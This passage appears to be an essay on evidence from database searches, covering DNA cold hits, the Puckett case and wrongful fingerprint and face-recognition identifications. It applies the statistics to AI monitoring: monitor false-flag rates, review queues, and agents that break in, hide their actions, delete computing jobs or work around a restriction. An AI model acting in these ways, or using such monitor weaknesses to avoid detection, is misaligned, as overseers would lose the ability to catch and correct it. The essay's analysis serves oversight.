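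Donnelly and Friedman replace the council's coin example with one about a piggy bank. Someone drops a biased coin into a piggy bank full of fair ones. You take out a handful and toss each coin 20 times. One lands heads every time, and the rest land heads about half the time. The coin with 20 heads is probably the biased one, and the ordinary results from the others make this slightly more likely. But here everyone knows that somebody put a biased coin in the bank, just as the police know that somebody left the DNA.

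### One search worked out both ways

Suppose a million people could have left a crime sample, all equally likely before the search. The database contains 100,000 of them, and the other 900,000 are outside it. One person in a million has the profile, so R is 1,000,000. The search finds exactly one match, so D is 99,999, N is 900,000 and m is 1.

| | This person is the source | Someone in the database is the source |
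| --- | --- | --- |
| Odds before the search | 1 to 999,999 | 1 to 9 |
| Likelihood ratio of the search result | about 1,111,110 | 10 |
| Odds after the search | about 1.11 to 1 | about 1.11 to 1 |
| Probability after the search | about 53% | about 53% |

The left-hand column follows Donnelly and Friedman, and the right-hand column follows Stockmarr. Their likelihood ratios differ by a factor of more than 100,000, but their starting odds differ by the same factor in the other direction. With equal starting probabilities, both methods give odds of R/N. The 900,000 people outside the database include, on average, 0.9 people who have the profile by chance, so the odds are 1 to 0.9.

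Clearing other people contributed very little. If the police had tested only this man, picked at random, and found that he matched, the probability would have been about 50%. Clearing the others raised it to 53%.

A cold hit often makes a weak case for a different reason: there may be no other evidence. In this example, a suspect who had looked just 1.2 times as suspicious as the average person before a single DNA test would end up with higher odds than the man from the database. Donnelly and Friedman think this difference in the other evidence may partly explain why people feel that a search weakens the match itself.

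*Forensic Identification* (2012) explains where the smaller likelihood ratio comes from. When everyone in the database is equally likely beforehand to be the source, the evidence that the database contains the source depends on the average likelihood ratio across its members. Here, one person has a ratio of 1,000,000 and the other 99,999 have a ratio of zero, so the average is 10.

The average can be less than one, which leads to a result that Donnelly and Friedman call bizarre. Suppose the crime sample has decayed and yields only a partial profile, which 1 person in 50,000 shares. One match among 100,000 people now has a ratio of 0.5 for the claim that the source is in the database. If the source were in the database, the search would probably have found more than one match, because about two other people would match by chance. So the probability that the source is in the database falls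 from 10% to about 5%. But the result is still strong evidence that the man who matched is the source, because it raises that probability from one in a million to the same 5%.

Mixing the two columns gives the wrong odds. A juror who starts with odds of 1 to 999,999 that this man left the sample and multiplies by the council's 10 will get about 1 to 100,000, when the odds should be slightly better than even. The opposite mistake, multiplying odds of 1 to 9 that the source is in the database by a ratio of a million, gives about 111,000 to 1. Donnelly and Friedman fear the first mistake. A jury wants to know whether the defendant left the sample, so it will probably apply any figure it hears to that question.

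### How later work reconciled the two sides

Meester and Sjerps, in *The evidential value in the DNA database search controversy* (2003), recommend focusing on the final odds because they think these avoid basic difficulties that likelihood ratios cause in such cases. In the worked example, that means reporting odds of 1.11 to 1 without arguing over whether the search result's likelihood ratio was a million or ten.

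Storvik and Egeland start from the council's concern, the risk of error when investigators make many comparisons. They assume, as the example above does, that the chance of the source being in the database equals the share of the population in the database. If the police ran 1,000 searches like the one in the example, each for a different crime, about 90 would find only the true source and about 81 would find only one person who matched by coincidence. The rest would find nobody or more than one person. If the police accused someone whenever a search found exactly one person, they would accuse the wrong person in about 8% of all searches, but in about 47% of the searches that led to an accusation.

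The 8% is close to the council's corrected figure, which here is 100,000 × 1 in a million, or 10%. The 47% is the chance that the man is innocent, calculated by Donnelly and Friedman's method. Storvik and Egeland argue that the second kind of figure is the relevant one, because a court sees only the cases in which somebody matched. They also note that the first kind is always smaller. The council meant its correction to protect defendants, but a juror who took "10%" for the chance of a wrongful accusation would greatly overestimate the chance that this defendant is guilty.

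Pawitan proposes a third likelihood ratio, which compares the hypothesis that the man who matched is the source with the hypothesis that nobody in the database is. He finds that this ratio is R, as in an ordinary case, and it is sound as a comparison of those two hypotheses. He then suggests combining R with the prior ratio for the source being in the database, because he takes the source being in the database to be equivalent to the man being the source. In the worked example the product is about 111,000, and reading it as odds would be the second of the two mistakes above. Storvik and Egeland report the statistician Philip Dawid's objection to this kind of step, which is that the two claims become equivalent only after the search.

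Pawitan also objects to Donnelly and Friedman's side. If a database contained only people who died before the crime, any match would be a coincidence, yet their formula would still give a likelihood ratio of R. This is less of a problem than it seems, because the starting odds that a dead person committed the crime are zero, and multiplying them by R leaves them at zero. But it is a good reason not to report a likelihood ratio alone.

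*DNA database matches* (2019) reviews the whole dispute and regards the mathematics as settled. The final odds have one correct value, and both R and R divided by the size of the database are legitimate steps towards it. Which to report depends on what the investigators asked and what they know, for example whether they had a suspect in mind when they ran the search and whether they know anything about the person who matched.

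Courts haven't settled whether searching a database weakens the evidence of a DNA match. According to Oxford University Press' *Searching DNA databases*, defence lawyers often multiply the match probability by the size of the database, and how to present these matches to juries "remains contentious". Statisticians also disagree about what they should tell courts. *Calculating the posterior odds from a single-match DNA database search* (2019) describes the prevailing view that they should report the likelihood ratio, because they can estimate it without knowing the rest of the case. The final odds also depend on the other evidence, which is for the jury to weigh.

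### The Puckett case

The choice of figure can look decisive in a real trial. Decades after Diana Sylvester's murder in California in 1972, a search of 338,000 DNA profiles produced one match, John Puckett. *False positives*, a post on a blog about Bayesian statistics, reports that an expert put the frequency of the profile among Caucasian men at 1 in 1.1 million. The other evidence was that Puckett had been in the area at the time and had previous convictions for rape.

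Before the trial, the defence's DNA expert, Bicka Barlow, argued that the court should follow the 1996 recommendation and multiply 1 in 1.1 million by 338,000, which gives about 0.3. On this view, the search had almost a one in three chance of finding somebody even if the murderer wasn't in the database, so the match was no longer strong evidence.

Neither figure is the probability that Puckett was innocent, which also depends on how many other men could have committed the murder. Suppose a million men outside the database were each as likely as Puckett to be the killer before anyone considered the DNA. The odds that he was the source of the DNA would then be 1.1 to 1, or about 52%. If his record and his presence in the area made him 20 times as likely as each of the others, the odds would be 22 to 1, or about 96%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the verdict should depend heavily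 on the other evidence, which neither "1 in 1.1 million" nor "0.3" reflects.

Barlow also cited searches that had found surprisingly many matches. *The value of cold-hits in DNA identification (2)*, a later post on the same blog, describes one in Arizona, where a database of 65,000 people contained 122 pairs who matched at 9 of 13 markers. A nine-marker profile has a frequency of 1 in 1.1 million, but the Arizona search had many chances to find a match. It compared everyone with everyone else, which makes about 2.1 billion pairs, and each pair could match at any 9 of the 13 markers, which makes 715 combinations. The search that found Puckett had far fewer chances of a coincidental match because it compared one fixed profile with 338,000 people.

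### Scanning more episodes

In the running example, about 0.9% of flagged episodes are bad. If the company scans more episodes of the same kind, the numbers of correct and false flags grow in proportion, so that share stays the same.

| Episodes scanned | Bad episodes flagged | Harmless episodes flagged | Probability that a flagged episode is bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
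| 1 million | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100 million | 9,000 | 999,900 | 0.9% |

A longer log is more likely to contain at least one false flag, but this doesn't weaken any single flag, because the monitor's verdict on one episode doesn't depend on how many others it reads. If the company applied the 1996 correction to a scan of a million episodes, it would divide the flag's likelihood ratio of 90 by a million and conclude that the odds of misconduct were 1 to 111 million instead of the correct 1 to 111.

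The same applies to incidents a company has already confirmed. When Anthropic expanded its search for break-ins by its models more than 3,000-fold, the evidence on each incident it had already found stayed just as strong.

But the extra episodes may be of a different kind. Suppose the company first scans a million episodes from coding agents, where 1 in 10,000 is bad, and then adds nine million ordinary chats, where 1 in a million is. A flag still has a likelihood ratio of 90 in both groups. A flagged coding episode keeps its odds of being bad at 1 to 111, but a flagged chat has odds of only about 1 to 11,000. If all the flags go into one queue without a record of their source, the reviewer has to treat each one as having odds of about 1 to 1,000. This is the AI equivalent of the m in Donnelly and Friedman's formula, and the remedy is to label each flag with its source. If the longer queue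 also leaves reviewers less time for each episode, hurried verdicts may make their confirmations weaker evidence, even though the flags are as good as before.

A company may also ask whether its log contains any misconduct at all. This resembles asking whether the source is somewhere in the database, and here the number of episodes scanned does matter. In a million harmless episodes, the monitor would raise 10,000 flags, give or take 100. If 100 of the million episodes were bad, it would raise about 10,089. The difference is smaller than the ordinary variation from one log to the next, so the number of flags is almost no evidence of whether anything went wrong. A single flag is even weaker evidence, because a log of this size would contain thousands of flags either way.

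Risk reports often make this kind of general claim, such as that a model sometimes hides what it is doing. If the only support is one flagged episode from a very large search, readers need to know how many such episodes the same search would have produced from a model that never hides anything. An engineer deciding whether to restore files after a particular episode instead needs the evidence about that episode and the base rate for episodes like it.

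Some monitoring systems also send reviewers a fixed number of episodes, such as the 50 most suspicious each week, even when no agent did anything wrong that week. Being in the top 50 is therefore poor evidence that an episode was bad, unless the company can compare its score with those normally seen in harmless weeks.

### Running more tests on each episode

The council's worry does apply when a company runs more kinds of tests on each episode, rather than the same test on more episodes. Suppose a detector for one kind of misconduct flags 90% of the episodes that contain it and 0.5% of harmless episodes, which makes its likelihood ratio 180. The company then runs 20 such detectors, each for a different kind of misconduct, and flags an episode if any detector does. If the detectors' errors are independent, the company now flags about 9.5% of harmless episodes, because each has 20 chances to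 be flagged. It also flags about 91% of bad episodes, so the likelihood ratio for "something in this episode was bad" is only about 9.5.

Reporting which detector fired barely changes the final odds, though it may seem to raise them. The ratio for that particular kind of misconduct is still 180, but if all 20 kinds are equally common, each starts with only a twentieth of the total odds. A twentieth of 180 is 9, about the same as before. As in the DNA dispute, a broad hypothesis and a narrow one lead to nearly the same final odds. The mistake is to combine the large ratio for the narrow hypothesis with the starting odds for the broad one.

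The dilution is harder to see when nobody counts the tests. An analyst might try 30 different monitor prompts on the same old transcripts and report the one that produced a striking result. Each harmless transcript then has 30 chances to look bad. This resembles the Arizona search more than the search that found Puckett. In an ordinary DNA search, the laboratory measures the crime sample first and can't adjust the profile later to fit someone in the database. A company can get similar protection by finalizing the monitor's instructions before running it on the log.

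### When there may be no culprit

Clearing some people strengthens the case against the rest only because exactly one person left the sample, so suspicion removed from one must fall on the others. A log of AI episodes has no fixed number of bad episodes and may contain none or hundreds. Clearing one episode therefore gives no reason to suspect the next, so the factor (1 + mD/N) disappears and the flag keeps its ordinary likelihood ratio.

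The strength of the evidence depends on whether you already know that the piggy bank contains a biased coin. Suppose the bank now holds a million coins, and the biased coin, if there is one, always lands heads. You toss every coin 20 times, and exactly one lands heads every time. If you saw somebody put a biased coin in, this must be it. But suppose there was only a 50% chance that anybody did. A million fair coins would produce exactly one run of 20 heads about 37% of the time, and a bank with one biased coin would do so about 39% of the time, so the result raises the probability that the bank contains a biased coin only from 50% to 51%.

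The evidence about the coin itself is still strong, since its probability of being biased has risen from one in two million to 51%. The conclusion is no longer certain because we didn't know beforehand that there was a biased coin to find. A company that scans its logs for scheming usually doesn't know beforehand whether there is any to find either.

Balding and Donnelly analyse a type of search that is closer to monitoring, in which police compare one man's profile with samples from many unsolved crimes. If the profile matches one sample, its failure to match the others hardly affects the case against him, because different people may have committed those crimes. The likelihood ratio is very slightly higher than in an ordinary case, but Balding and Donnelly call the two "effectively identical" in practice. The same should hold for a monitor that compares many separate episodes with one description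 of misconduct.

Sometimes an AI company does know that there is a culprit. Suppose that computing jobs vanish overnight and that one of ten agents with access must have deleted them. The company has logs for nine of the ten. Only one log contains a command that could have deleted the jobs, and 1 in 20 innocent agents would have such a command in its log. With R = 20, D = 8, N = 1 and equal starting odds, the odds that this agent was responsible are 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%. If the company had looked at that log alone, the odds would have been 20 to 9, or about 69%. Ruling out the other eight agents therefore raises the probability from 69% to 95%. If the company also had the tenth log and found no such command in it, it would know that this agent was responsible.

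That calculation assumes the guilty agent's log would contain the command, but logs can be incomplete or falsified. Balding and Donnelly note that the bonus shrinks if a test can wrongly clear the true source, but remains as long as the test clears innocent people more often. In the example, an agent whose log has a gap on the night in question should be counted in N, the agents not yet searched, and one such agent would cut the odds from 20:1 to 10:1.

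Unlike crimes by different people, many AI episodes also involve the same model and the same instructions. When OpenAI found that its own wording had encouraged an agent to work around a restriction, other agents with that wording became more suspect too. Clearing episodes can have the opposite effect. If reviewers examine 500 flags for repeated login attempts and find them all harmless, the next flag of that type is less likely to be correct. In a DNA search, by contrast, clearing other people slightly strengthens the remaining match.

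### Where the false-flag rate comes from

Geneticists calculate the match probability in a DNA case by estimating how common each marker is and multiplying the results, on the assumption that the markers are independent. If ten markers each match one unrelated person in four, the match probability is about 1 in a million, and nobody has to test a million people to find it. The company can't calculate a monitor's false-flag rate this way, so it has to run the monitor on episodes that it knows to be harmless and count the flags.

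It takes many harmless episodes to show that a monitor's false-flag rate is very low. The National Academies give a rule for this in another context. If an event hasn't happened in any of the trials so far, the expected number of events in that many trials could still be as high as three, with 95% confidence. A monitor that raises no flags on 300 harmless episodes may therefore have a false-flag rate of up to 1%. To show that the rate was below 1 in a million, as for the DNA profile in the worked example, the company would need about three million harmless episodes without a flag.

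The average rate can also be wrong for the episode in question. Geneticists have the same difficulty with DNA profiles that are more common in some groups than in others. The council's committee found that estimates based on different groups were usually within a factor of ten of each other. A tenfold error hardly matters when the match probability is 1 in a billion, because it still leaves 1 in 100 million, but it can reduce a monitor's likelihood ratio from 90 to 9.

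Errors of that size are easy to imagine. Suppose the monitor flags 0.5% of harmless episodes in ordinary work but 10.5% in security testing, where agents probe for weaknesses as part of their job. If security testing makes up 5% of the log, the overall rate is 1%, as in the running example. If the monitor also catches 90% of bad episodes in both groups, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 180 in ordinary work and less than 9 in security testing, rather than the company's overall figure of 90.

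DNA evidence also depends on a measured error rate. Donnelly and Friedman leave laboratory mistakes out of their calculations, but they cite scholars who think such mistakes are often far more plausible than a chance match. If a laboratory wrongly reports a match in 1 of every 10,000 comparisons between different people, the likelihood ratio of its matches can't exceed 10,000, even if only one person in a billion has the profile.

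The council's 1992 advice therefore applies more strongly to monitors than it did to DNA. Donnelly and Friedman could fairly call it wasteful to withhold the first match from the jury, because they knew how strong that evidence was. A company that hasn't measured its false-flag rate doesn't know how strong a flag is as evidence, and fresh evidence about the episode at least isn't subject to that uncertainty.

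## How have false matches come to be confirmed?

Donnelly and Friedman hold that searching a database does not weaken a DNA match, but they are less confident about the evidence gathered afterwards. In what they call a confirmation case, the police already suspect someone, perhaps because a witness identified him, and then test his DNA. In a trawl case, the police find him through the DNA search and then look for other evidence. Donnelly and Friedman warn that the match may taint this later evidence through suggestion, because detectives, witnesses and examiners may see what the match has led them to expect. In several well-documented cases, a database search led to the wrong person, and one human after another agreed with the result.

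### Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint

On March 11, 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid and killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and asked the FBI for help. A computer search of millions of prints gave the FBI 20 candidates. An examiner compared them with the Madrid print and concluded that it came from Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner verified the identification, and a unit chief reviewed it and agreed.

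The FBI arrested Mayfield on May 6. A court then appointed an outside expert to review the identification, and on May 19 the expert also agreed with it. The same day, Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. The court released Mayfield to home detention the next day, and the FBI withdrew its identification on May 24.

*A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, 2006) explains how four experienced people made the same mistake. The computer had found a close non-match, an item from a different source that closely resembles the one searched for. Daoud's prints weren't in the database, so every candidate was wrong, but the program was designed to list the most similar prints it could find. Examiners compare "points", the places where a ridge in the print ends or splits. Ten of the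 points the FBI used to identify Mayfield later helped other FBI examiners identify Daoud.

Donnelly and Friedman's claim about searches concerns the match itself, whose strength depends on how rare the shared features are, so Mayfield's case doesn't contradict it. But a search can change how strong an examiner's agreement is as evidence. Suppose an examiner recognises 90% of true matches. The examiner wrongly declares a match once in 1,000 times when comparing prints from two random people, but once in ten times when one print is the closest out of millions. The examiner's agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 900 for a random pair and only 9 for a pair that the computer selected. These figures are invented, but an error rate measured on random pairs would clearly have been the wrong one to apply to Mayfield.

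Although the prints were similar, they also differed, and the Inspector General found that the examiners could have avoided the error by following their own principles more strictly. Once they had found the ten points, they began to see further features in the blurry Madrid print because Mayfield's clear prints had them. They gave weight to tiny details such as pores, even though some of these appeared in only one of several copies of Mayfield's prints, and they dismissed other tiny details that didn't agree. None of the tiny details they relied on turned out to correspond to Daoud's finger. The examiners must have taken each one as further support for the match, even though the match had led them to see it.

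Under the FBI's rules, a single difference between two prints rules out an identification unless the examiner has a valid explanation for it, so comparing prints will never clear anyone if examiners can always find an explanation. The whole upper left part of the Madrid print didn't fit Mayfield's. The examiners decided that it came from a separate touch, possibly by another finger or another person, even though the ridges flowed consistently across the gap and the pressure was the same on both sides. They also explained several other differences. Each explanation was plausible by itself, but the Inspector General concluded that the identification needed too many of them.

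It is less clear how much the second examiner's knowledge of the first one's answer contributed to the error. Some members of an international panel convened by the FBI thought it had tainted the verification. The Inspector General considered the verification's lack of independence a possible cause but could not say definitively that it had played a part. Several panellists also blamed overconfidence in the computer search, but the Inspector General rejected that explanation.

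The FBI had a good opportunity to discover the mistake before it arrested anyone. On April 13, it learned that the Spanish laboratory had compared the prints and reached a negative result. Two days later, the FBI Laboratory repeated that it was "absolutely confident", without having found out why the Spanish examiners disagreed. It then sent an examiner to Madrid to explain the identification. The Inspector General thinks the FBI should first have learned the reasons for the disagreement and given the prints to a new examiner who had not committed to an answer. Because the FBI challenged only the verdict that disagreed with its own, the number of experts who agreed was a poor guide to whether they were right.

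Meanwhile, agents had been watching Mayfield around the clock. They learned that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute, but they found nothing that specifically linked him to the bombings. Facts like these can seem significant once someone is a suspect, and the FBI had looked for them only because of the fingerprint.

### Robert Williams and Porcha Woodruff

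Face recognition software compares a picture of an unknown person with a database of photographs and lists the most similar faces. As with the fingerprint search, the right person may not be on the list or even in the database. Police often choose one face from the list and put it in a photo lineup, usually with five pictures of people they know to be innocent, called fillers. They then ask a witness whether the culprit is in the lineup.

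In October 2018, a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit. *Expert Witness Report* (King, 2023), written for Robert Williams's lawsuit over his arrest for the theft, describes how the police came to suspect Williams. The Michigan State Police searched about 49 million images with two programs, each of which returned 243 candidates. An old driving licence photo of Williams was ninth on one list. The other list didn't include him, and neither included his current licence photo, although it was in the database. A search of an FBI system returned no candidates.

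The analyst who chose Williams's photo rated the picture of the thief as poor and noted that features including the thief's hairline, ears, eyebrows and jawline were hidden or unclear. A supervisor approved the match four minutes after receiving it. The Detroit police then showed a photo lineup to an employee of the shop's security contractor, who picked Williams but had never seen the thief in person and had only watched the same video as the police. The identification was therefore another comparison of a photo with the video, and it could not correct for anything the video didn't show. Police arrested Williams in January 2020, and within days the detective decided that he wasn't the man in the video.

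The witness in Porcha Woodruff's case had spent several hours with the woman police were looking for. He had just met her, in Detroit in January 2023, and her companion then robbed him at gunpoint and took his car. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) describes what followed. Police ran a face search on a gas station video of the woman and got 73 candidates. One investigator narrowed these down to Woodruff, an analyst reviewed the choice, and a manager confirmed it. The court record does not explain how the investigator chose her. The victim then picked Woodruff from a lineup, and a police captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate approved the arrest warrant.

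By then, seven people had endorsed the match or acted on it. When the officer in charge saw Woodruff after her arrest, she realised at once that they had the wrong person, because Woodruff was eight months pregnant and the woman in the video was not.

The police already had evidence that could have tested the match. The day before the lineup, they had arrested a man driving the stolen car. He recognised the woman's picture, called her Trinidad, the name the victim had also given, and said they were Facebook friends. Woodruff's criminal record also mentioned a tattoo on her upper right arm, but the officer hadn't seen one on the woman in the video. The judge noted that this could have an innocent explanation, such as the tattoo being too small to see. But asking who Trinidad was would have tested the match in a way that showing Woodruff's face to more people could not.

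### Why a blind lineup isn't enough

In a blind lineup, the officer in charge doesn't know which photo shows the suspect, so they can't give the witness hints. Another detective had put together the lineup with Woodruff's photo, but the investigating officer was in the room and asked the victim whether he was sure. A blind lineup would have removed that possible influence, but it would still have included Woodruff's photo, which was there because software had flagged her as similar to the woman in the video.

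Witnesses also go by resemblance, so the more an innocent person looks like the culprit, the more likely a witness is to pick that person. Software that searches millions of faces for the best likeness is therefore also searching for the innocent people a witness is most likely to pick. Even an honest witness with a good memory who knows nothing about the search will tend to repeat the software's mistake.

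The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), which supported Woodruff's lawsuit, makes this argument. It quotes a legal scholar, Henry Perritt, who wrote that a witness's agreement may depend so heavily on the software's match that it "lacks independence". The brief also cites Margaret Kovera, an expert on eyewitness identification who prepared a report for Williams's lawsuit. The police had chosen the fillers in his lineup from photos they had saved, so Kovera considered it highly probable that Williams looked more like the thief than any of the fillers did. Research has repeatedly found that witnesses are more likely to pick an innocent suspect when the fillers don't look much like the culprit.

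Better fillers would therefore help, and the police could use other people from the software's list if they knew them to be innocent. If all six faces resembled the culprit equally, a mistaken witness would pick the suspect only one time in six. But lookalike fillers make a guilty suspect harder to recognise. The invented figures below compare these lineups with one for a suspect found through a DNA search, which doesn't depend on appearance.

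| | Suspect found through DNA | Suspect found by face search, ordinary fillers | Suspect found by face search, lookalike fillers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Witness picks the suspect, who is guilty | 60% | 60% | 45% |
| Witness picks the suspect, who is innocent | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio if the witness picks the suspect | 12 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Likelihood ratio if the witness doesn't | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

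Suppose a detective thinks there is a 20% chance that the suspect is guilty, and the witness then picks the suspect. That pick would raise the probability to 75% if DNA had led to the suspect, but only to about 33% if a face search had and the lineup used ordinary fillers. A detective who treated the two identifications alike would be far too confident in the second case, even if both lineups were perfectly blind. A blind reviewer of a flagged AI transcript is in much the same position as the witness in the second case.

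### A witness who didn't pick the suspect

In *R v Adams*, an English rape case from the 1990s, a DNA match led the police to Denis Adams, but the victim didn't pick him out of an identity parade. Donnelly and Friedman cite the case as an example of a trawl in which most of the other evidence may point towards innocence.

An innocent man who shared the attacker's DNA profile would probably not look like the attacker, so the victim would probably not have picked him. The parade was therefore a test of the match. With the table's figures, an identification would have multiplied the odds of guilt by 12, and the victim's failure to identify Adams cuts them by more than half. He could still have been guilty, because victims sometimes fail to recognise an attacker and a match on a very rare DNA profile can outweigh a good deal of contrary evidence. Two juries convicted him, the second at a retrial.

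A confirmation is informative to the extent that the check would probably have failed if the match had been wrong. The victim's view of Adams met this condition, and the security employee's view of Williams hardly did. How investigators respond to a failed check also matters. When Spain reported a negative result, the FBI defended its identification.

### Hiding the search behind the witness

Donnelly and Friedman were content to let lawyers argue before the jury about whether a search had tainted later evidence. That works only if the defence knows there was a search. In *Witness-Washing Facial Recognition Technology* (2025), the legal scholar Nathan Rouse argued that the defence often doesn't know, because police run a face search, put the result in a lineup and tell the court only that a witness picked the defendant. Rouse uses "witness-washing" to mean making an algorithm's output part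 of a human decision and then presenting that decision as entirely human.

Rouse estimates that police in the United States use face recognition in tens or hundreds of thousands of investigations a year. They first adopted it in 2001, but Rouse found only three appellate decisions that had examined it, and none assessed its reliability. The ACLU cites a Washington Post investigation of records from 15 states, covering more than 1,000 criminal cases, which found that the authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about the software.

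The jury in these trials never hears about the software, so nobody counts the same evidence twice. But the jury will probably treat the identification as an ordinary one, as if its likelihood ratio were 12 rather than 2 (see the table above). An AI company could create the same false impression by announcing that its safety staff had identified an incident without mentioning that a monitor had selected what they read.

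Hiding the search can also deprive the defence of useful evidence. Rouse describes the case of Richard Jones, who spent nearly two decades in prison for a robbery. Other prisoners told Jones that he looked just like Richard Amos, who turned out to have lived at an address connected with the crime. The witness who had identified Jones couldn't tell the two men apart in side-by-side pictures, and Jones was freed. Jones learned of his lookalike by luck, but a face search produces a list of lookalikes. The search that flagged Woodruff returned 72 other candidates, and a defence lawyer could have used their photos to argue that the victim might easily have confused her with someone else.

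### Treating a match as a lead only

Police forces usually answer that a face match is only a lead and that the evidence comes later. A Maryland appeals court accepted this view in *Geiger v. State* (2017). According to Rouse, it held that reliability "does not matter" because the computer's identification is "simply a guide to put the investigator on the right track". This view has some merit, since detectives also follow anonymous tips without first proving them reliable, and a wrong lead does little harm if the next step exposes it.

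The National Research Council's 1992 advice on DNA searches was similar, but it called for a follow-up test on different markers, and a coincidental match on the first set makes a match on the second hardly any more likely. A lineup after a face search tests the suspect's appearance again, so a coincidental resemblance that led the software to a false match may well mislead the witness too. The leads-only rule protects innocent people only if the later evidence doesn't depend on the same resemblance.

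Detroit already had such a rule when its officers arrested Woodruff. Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues* reports that the department defended the software and blamed a detective's handling of the lineup. But its chief acknowledged that police could taint a lineup by including the person who looked most like the suspect. In 2024, the city paid Williams $300,000 and agreed to stricter rules. To seek an arrest warrant, its police now need "additional independent reliable evidence" beyond a face match and a lineup. A face match alone no longer justifies holding a lineup.

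### What the courts have decided

Woodruff lost her lawsuit against the officer in August 2025. Michigan Public's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* (2025) reports that her lawyer planned to appeal. The ruling doesn't settle whether face recognition had tainted the lineup, because Woodruff's side chose not to adopt the ACLU's argument. The judge found that argument far from weak, but said the officer would probably have had immunity even so, since she had no warning from earlier cases that relying on the technology in this way might be unlawful.

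A federal judge in Kentucky was firmer in November 2026, refusing for now to grant immunity to a detective who had allegedly relied on a face match alone to identify Alain Vizcay Osorio as a cheque fraudster. Prosecutors had dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he hadn't been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports the judge's view that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective denies wrongdoing, and the suit continues.

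This ruling might not have helped Woodruff, because the police had corroboration from a witness who picked her out of a lineup. The Detroit ruling left open whether that kind of corroboration is good enough. If courts require only some human agreement, police can satisfy them with a lineup that the search has already made unreliable.

Other cases concern disclosure and compensation. In *State v. Tolbert*, which has gone to an Ohio appeals court, police investigating a killing in Cleveland ran a convenience store video through face recognition software. The ACLU of Ohio objects that the police hid this when they applied for a search warrant. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports on a Tennessee woman who was detained for six months over thefts in North Dakota and is suing for $10 million.

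### How often does this happen?

We can't tell from these cases how often people confirm a false match. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen recent wrongful arrests linked to the technology. That count includes only mistakes that somebody discovered, often through luck or unusually clear evidence, so its small size relative to the tens or hundreds of thousands of investigations a year doesn't show that such mistakes are rare. Spanish police found the real source of the print in Mayfield's case, Woodruff was visibly pregnant, and Osorio could show that he was somewhere else. An innocent person who had no alibi and didn't know about the search might never be counted.

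The cases can also make witnesses seem less reliable than they are. In all three Detroit arrests that the ACLU describes (the third was of Michael Oliver), the witness picked the wrong person. But if a witness says that the culprit isn't in the lineup, the police will often drop the suspect, and there will be no wrongful arrest to report. So we can't tell from these cases how often witnesses reject a lookalike. Close non-matches between fingerprints are just as hard to count. The Inspector General found no systematic study of how often two people's prints resemble each other as strongly as Mayfield's and Daoud's did, only anecdotes suggesting that it is extremely rare.

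Counting how often witnesses pick fillers gives a partial measure of mistaken identifications, because the police know that fillers are innocent. Rouse cites a study in which about 37% of witnesses picked one. That figure leaves out witnesses who picked an innocent suspect, an error researchers can rarely count in real cases because it looks the same as a correct identification.

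## How far does knowing the earlier answer change an examiner's verdict?

The second FBI examiner who compared Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint with the one from Madrid knew that a colleague had already declared a match. The Inspector General couldn't say whether this had affected the second examiner's conclusion. Real cases rarely show whether such knowledge matters, because nobody learns what the same examiner would have concluded without it. Experimenters can test this by showing people the same evidence with different information about what others think of it.

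To measure a flag's effect on false confirmations, we need to compare how often people wrongly declare a match when they know someone else has found one with how often they do so when they don't know the earlier answer. Several of the best-known experiments measured something else.

### Examiners who judged their own old cases

Dave Charlton, who supervised a British police fingerprint laboratory, was certain that outside information wouldn't change examiners' minds. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*, he urged the cognitive neuroscientist Itiel Dror not to waste his time on an experiment. They ran it anyway and reported the result in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006).

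Researchers tested five examiners, who had 17 years' experience on average. Each had agreed to being tested at some point in the next 12 months without being told when. A colleague gave each examiner a pair of prints that the same examiner had declared a match about five years earlier, in a real investigation, but said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case. Two other experts who knew nothing about the study had confirmed that all five pairs matched.

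The examiners were told to ignore the story and judge only the prints, and they could take as long as they liked. One again found a match. Three now said the prints definitely came from different people, and one said there wasn't enough information to decide.

Five people is a tiny sample, and no comparison group judged old prints again without the story. Dror and colleagues reply that if they had tested ten times as many examiners and nobody else had changed their answer, about 10% would still have been susceptible. This reply is weak because examiners are inconsistent even when nobody misleads them. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) cite research in which examiners who saw the same prints twice reached a different conclusion about 10% of the time. However, if each of the five examiners had only a 10% chance of changing their answer, at least four would do so in about one in 2,000 such experiments.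 The result therefore shows that a strong hint can overturn an expert's verdict, but the sample is far too small to show how often this happens.

The hint also pushed the examiners away from a match, so it caused missed matches rather than false ones. The equivalent in AI monitoring is a reviewer who wrongly dismisses a flag after hearing that it is a well-known false alarm. The experiment does not provide a false confirmation rate.

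Slides from the National Academies describe a second experiment that Dror and Charlton ran in 2006, using milder and more ordinary information. Six examiners each received eight pairs of prints from their own past cases. They had originally called half of these pairs matches and half non-matches, and had rated half of each kind as difficult. Four of the pairs came with information about the case, for example that the suspect had confessed, and the other four came with none.

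Examiners changed 4 of the 24 verdicts they gave with case information (17%) and 2 of the 24 they gave without any (8%), so the information can account for only about half of the 17% that writers often attribute to it. Even that effect is uncertain, because if the information had no effect, at least four of the six changes would still fall among the 24 verdicts given with it about a third of the time, and one examiner made three of the six. The 17% also combines changes from match to non-match with changes in the other direction, so it isn't a false confirmation rate.

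Five of the six changes concerned difficult prints. In the sixth, an examiner reversed an easy match after receiving information that pointed to a non-match.

### Knowing a colleague's verdict

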